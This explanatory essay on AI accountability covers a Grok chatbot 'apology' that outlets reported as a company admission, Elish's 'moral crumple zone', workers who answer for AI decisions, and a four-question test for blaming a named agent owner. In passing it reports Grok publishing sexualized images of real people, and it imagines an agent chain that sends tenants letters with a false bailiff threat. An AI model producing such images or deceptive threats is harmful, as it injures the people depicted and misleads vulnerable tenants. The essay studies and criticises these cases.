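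News outlets mostly reported the first message. *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* collects headlines, including one from Newsweek saying that Grok "Apologizes" and one from Reuters that began "Grok says". The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk's X Admits Grok AI Created Twisted Child Images* went further and presented the chatbot's text as an admission by the company. Yet according to User Mag, xAI's only official response at the time was an automatic email reading "Legacy media lies."

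The journalists had some excuse, since Grok posts from an account that xAI controls. But nobody at xAI had approved the text, and a user outside the company had chosen its tone. That user had also asked for an explanation of what had happened, so even the "failure in safeguards" may have been a plausible guess. The reliability of a model's account of itself matters less here than whether anyone at the company endorsed it.

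Grok was still publishing images of women in swimsuits or various states of undress while headlines suggested that somebody had taken responsibility and was fixing the problem. A Wired review cited by Techdirt found that it published at least 90 such images in under five minutes. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that on 14 January the company did announce technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people into revealing clothing. The same day, Musk denied knowing of any "naked underage images" from Grok, according to *Elon Musk says unaware of Grok generating explicit images of minors* (2026). His denial doesn't strictly contradict the generated apology, which described clothed girls, but it is far from contrite.

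Fortune (2026) reports that Malaysia's communications regulator was investigating X users who had broken the law and would summon a company representative. A reporter can also look beyond the chatbot by finding the prompt that produced an apology, asking the model for the opposite to see whether it writes that too, and calling the company. Until a named person confirms the apology, it is the chatbot's output and not the company's position.

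### The moral crumple zone

A *moral crumple zone* is a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over the failure. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared this role to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming a person with little control protects the technology and the companies behind it.

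One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A light on the control panel had gone out, so the operators thought the valve was closed, but the light showed only whether the valve was receiving an electrical signal to open. More than 100 alarms went off within minutes, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. They believed the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

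The presidential commission that investigated found that the operators' actions had turned a minor incident into a serious accident, but it also criticised their training, their procedures and the design of the control room. Replacing the operators would have left the misleading light in place for the next shift.

### Workers who defend decisions they did not make

Some office workers are now in a milder version of this position. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 people in the United States who regularly used AI at work, six in healthcare, five in finance and five in management. The AI had a different role in each field:

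- **Assistant.** A radiologist gets suggestions from the AI, but makes the final decision and answers for it.
- **Arbiter.** The AI approves or refuses a loan, and a bank employee has to explain the result to the customer.
- **Manager.** The AI assigns shifts or recommends a course of action, and workers who depart from it have to justify themselves.

Lee and colleagues call the bank employees "explainers-of-record". One employee said of customers who had been turned down, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." Another had seen the AI approve one of two very similar applicants and refuse the other, and could only apologize. Some had met customers who went bankrupt after a medical emergency or a natural disaster, but had little opportunity to enter such facts or change the decision. Lee and colleagues call this an *accountability-authority asymmetry*, because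 the AI now makes the decision while the worker still has to answer for it.

Sixteen interviews can't show how common the problem is, and because all the arbiters worked in finance, the difficulty could be partly specific to lending. The study also shows workers explaining decisions, but not employers punishing them for those decisions. Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026), which draws on several years of fieldwork in banking, recruitment and biotechnology, also describes employees who must defend AI decisions that they often don't fully understand. The terms of service examined in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) also make users responsible for an agent's output, however much the agent did on its own.

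Many agents work in longer chains than a loan decision involves. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes a conceptual paper in the journal *Digital Society* on a "responsibility cascade", in which moral responsibility diminishes over the steps of a workflow. Suppose one agent selects tenants, a second writes them letters containing a false threat, and a third sends the letters. The manager who approved the plan never saw a letter, the clerk who checked the list of tenants never saw the plan, and the technician who connected the email account saw neither the plan nor a letter. Each can truthfully say that the false threat arose somewhere else.

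A cascade can end with one person becoming a "crumple zone", taking the blame for something they had little control over. When nobody seems responsible and the tenant's lawyer is calling, the company may blame whoever clicked the last button.

### Naming an owner for every agent

A popular remedy is to give every agent a named human owner. SmarterArticles reports that MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group consulted 29 experts in September 2026, and 72 per cent agreed that governance will fail if it treats agents as autonomous decision makers. The resulting article recommends naming an accountable human for every decision and governing the whole system, including developers and deployers, not just the agent.

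A named owner gives the tenant someone to question and makes it harder for the company to blame the AI. An owner who knows she will have to explain an agent's mistakes also has a reason to insist on tests before it starts work.

But naming someone on a form is much easier than giving them any power. SmarterArticles warns that the person named may be an employee who did not design the system, can't fully inspect it and could hardly have stopped it. It is also not obvious whom to name. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) leaves open whether responsibility should lie with the agent's owner, the user who triggered the act or the organisation that deployed the agent.

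The rule is still worth having if it settles only who must answer and leaves blame for later. A company should also let the proposed owner refuse the role, or accept it on conditions such as the right to pause the agent. If nobody with that right will accept, the company learns before launch that none of them is willing to answer for the agent. Lee and colleagues suggest that organisations ask in advance where the AI sits in the chain of decisions, where accountability for its outputs will fall, and what the workers there will need.

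### Four questions about a named person

Before blaming anyone for failing to stop an agent, the complaint handler should ask whether that person had the information, authority, time and means to stop it.

| Question | Good sign | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| **Information**: could she see what the agent was about to do, and the facts that made it wrong? | The letter and the tenant's records are open side by side | She sees only a summary that the agent wrote |
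| **Authority**: could she refuse? | She has rejected letters before without trouble | Each rejection counts against her performance target |
| **Time**: could she check before the act took effect? | The agent waits for her | The agent acts first and notifies her afterwards |
| **Means**: would her refusal have worked? | She has tested the pause button | She has to email a supplier and hope |

Time is a growing problem because, as AIhub notes, autonomous systems can act faster than human overseers can intercept them.

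A single "no" normally clears the employee of blame for not stopping the act, because she needed all four, unless she caused the problem herself, for example by ignoring training or telling her manager that she was checking everything when she wasn't. Whenever the answer is no, the handler should find out who could have supplied what was missing and ask that person the same four questions. Otherwise, clearing the employee would put the blame back on the model.

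Suppose the property company names Nadia as the owner of its rent agent. She approves 400 of its letters in an eight-hour day, which leaves at most 72 seconds for each. One letter falsely tells a tenant that bailiffs are coming, and the log shows that Nadia approved it.

She could have found the truth, because the court records are in another system that she can open. She had the authority to reject any letter, and the reject button worked. So the case turns on time. Looking up a court record takes six minutes, and reading a routine letter takes 30 seconds. That day, 60 of the 400 letters mentioned legal action:

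| Task | Calculation | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Letters that mention legal action | 60 × 6 minutes | 6 hours |
| Routine letters | 340 × 30 seconds | 2 hours 50 minutes |
| Total | | 8 hours 50 minutes |

Nadia could not have done the job properly even if she had skipped lunch. The average of 72 seconds doesn't prove this by itself, because if only 20 letters had mentioned legal action, the work would have taken 5 hours 10 minutes and she would have had time.

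Next, we can ask the same questions about the manager who set Nadia's workload. He could see the daily totals, had the authority to lower them or assign a second reviewer, and had known about the volume for months. He could also have told the agent to hold back any letter she had not had time to check. All four answers are yes, so he is a much better candidate for blame. If he had asked for a second reviewer and a director had refused, we would then ask these questions about the director.

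Nadia still owes an account of what she saw and how she decided. She would also deserve blame if she had received only 40 letters that day, giving her 12 minutes for each, but had approved this one after three seconds.

The company can also test whether the job is doable by planting 20 letters with known false threats in the queue and intercepting any that reviewers approve. If several careful reviewers each catch only about 6 of them at the normal pace, an approval in the log is poor evidence that anybody could realistically have stopped the letter.
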